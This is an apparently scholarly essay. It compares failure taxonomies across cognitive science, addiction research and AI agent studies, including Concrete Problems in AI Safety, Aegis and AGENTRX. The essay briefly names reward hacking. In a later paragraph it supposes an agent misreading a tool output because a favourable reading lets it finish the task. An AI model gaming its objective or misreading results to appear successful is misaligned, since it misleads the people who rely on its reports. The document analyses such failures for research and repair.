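The vision scientist David Marr proposed three levels for studying an information-processing system: the problem it solves (computational), the procedure it follows (algorithmic) and its physical machinery (implementational). Schulz and Dayan place both the wrong problem and the wrong environment at the computational level, the wrong solution at the algorithmic level, and hardware flaws at the implementational level.

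Moutoussis and colleagues name five points where decision-making can break down: the states a person can consider, the rules linking states to evidence, the inference from evidence back to states, the utilities, and the person's model of what their actions will achieve. Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008) identified ten vulnerabilities to addiction, which also include a poor balance between planning and habit, and changes in how the body adjusts to a drug.

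*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early division for AI, grouping five research problems by origin. Harmful side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Scalable supervision is the problem of an objective that is impractical to evaluate often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift produce bad behaviour through the learning process. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) calls the 2016 paper the classic statement of the modern AI safety problem.

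Bi and colleagues, by contrast, started from records of what AI agents did. Their ten failure modes fall under reasoning, control flow (such as stopping too early or repeating a step) and action. The table applies each division to the same four cases.

| Case | Marr's levels | Moutoussis and colleagues | Redish and colleagues | Amodei and colleagues | Bi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
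| A drug creates a false reward signal | Computational, with an implementational cause | Utilities | Reward-like signals | Reward hacking | None |
| The forgetful forager uses only its latest result | Algorithmic | Inference | Changed learning rate | None | Context miss |
| The pessimistic forager keeps its old prior | Computational | Repertoire, which covers priors | Misclassified situation | Distributional shift | None |
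| An agent's action contradicts its plan | Depends on the cause | None | None | None | Action mismatch |

Marr's levels are most useful for explaining a cause, because they connect a physical event to its effect on choices. They are less useful for choosing a repair, because they put the drug user and the pessimistic forager at the same level, although only the forager would benefit from new experience. Treatment can also work at a different level from the symptoms. Schulz and Dayan point to antidepressants, which act on brain chemistry but relieve problems in a person's thinking.

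The 2016 grouping was a way of dividing up research. Its middle category covers cases where people cannot check every decision an AI system makes, whereas the wrong solution comes from limits on the system's own computation. In the threefold division, poor supervision would usually count as a wrong objective, because the system learns from the more limited feedback people can provide.

Redish and colleagues designed their list with treatment in mind, and expect each vulnerability to have its own symptoms. Redish's later chapter reports that methadone for heroin and patches for nicotine have been very successful, while stimulant and alcohol addictions have been much harder to treat with drugs. We would expect this if addictions have different causes, although chemists may not have found the right drugs yet. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* proposes a more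 specific link between a treatment and how people make decisions. Contingency management, which rewards patients for staying off a drug, may work because a concrete alternative, available soon, makes people deliberate instead of acting on habit.

Treatment may not need as many as ten categories. *Different vulnerabilities for addiction may contribute to the same phenomena* (2008), a commentary on the list, suggests that fewer, more basic vulnerabilities might be enough, and notes that "impulsivity" covers several of the ten. In their reply, *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (2008), Redish and colleagues accepted that further work was needed to show whether the list helps to identify and treat different groups of patients.

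*Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) classifies AI agents' failures with repairs in mind. The study examined 142 failed runs, found six kinds of failure, and matched five of them to changes in the software around the agent. For example, if agents made mistakes in ranking or comparing results, the software did the ranking for them. These changes raised average success rates by 6.7% to 12.5% without altering the agents. A repair can therefore also work by removing the need for the faulty part.

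Counting errors requires categories that different people apply consistently. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sorted 170 failed runs into nine categories by the first error from which the agent never recovered. Three people who independently labelled 30 of the runs had an average agreement of 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The mix of errors differed greatly between settings. Requests that left out necessary information accounted for a third of the failures in a simulated shop's customer service, but none in a set of open-ended web and file tasks. Misreading a tool's output accounted for between 20.5% and 34.1% of failures in every setting.

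People can label errors consistently without identifying what caused them. An agent might misread an output because it skimmed a long document (approximate inference), because its training data used a different format (a prior learned from a bad environment), or because a favourable reading let it finish the task (a wrong objective). Barke and colleagues would put all three in the same category. An engineer could use their categories to find the most common error, and the threefold division to work out why it happens.

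None of these schemes determines whether a fault is worth repairing. Redish follows the philosopher of psychiatry Jerome Wakefield in separating dysfunction, where a system does not work as it was meant to, from harm, which depends on what a society wants to change. Synaesthesia, in which people may see colours when they hear sounds, is an unusual but harmless brain function. Tribal wars do enormous harm, but Redish thinks they probably reflect naturally evolved human behaviour.
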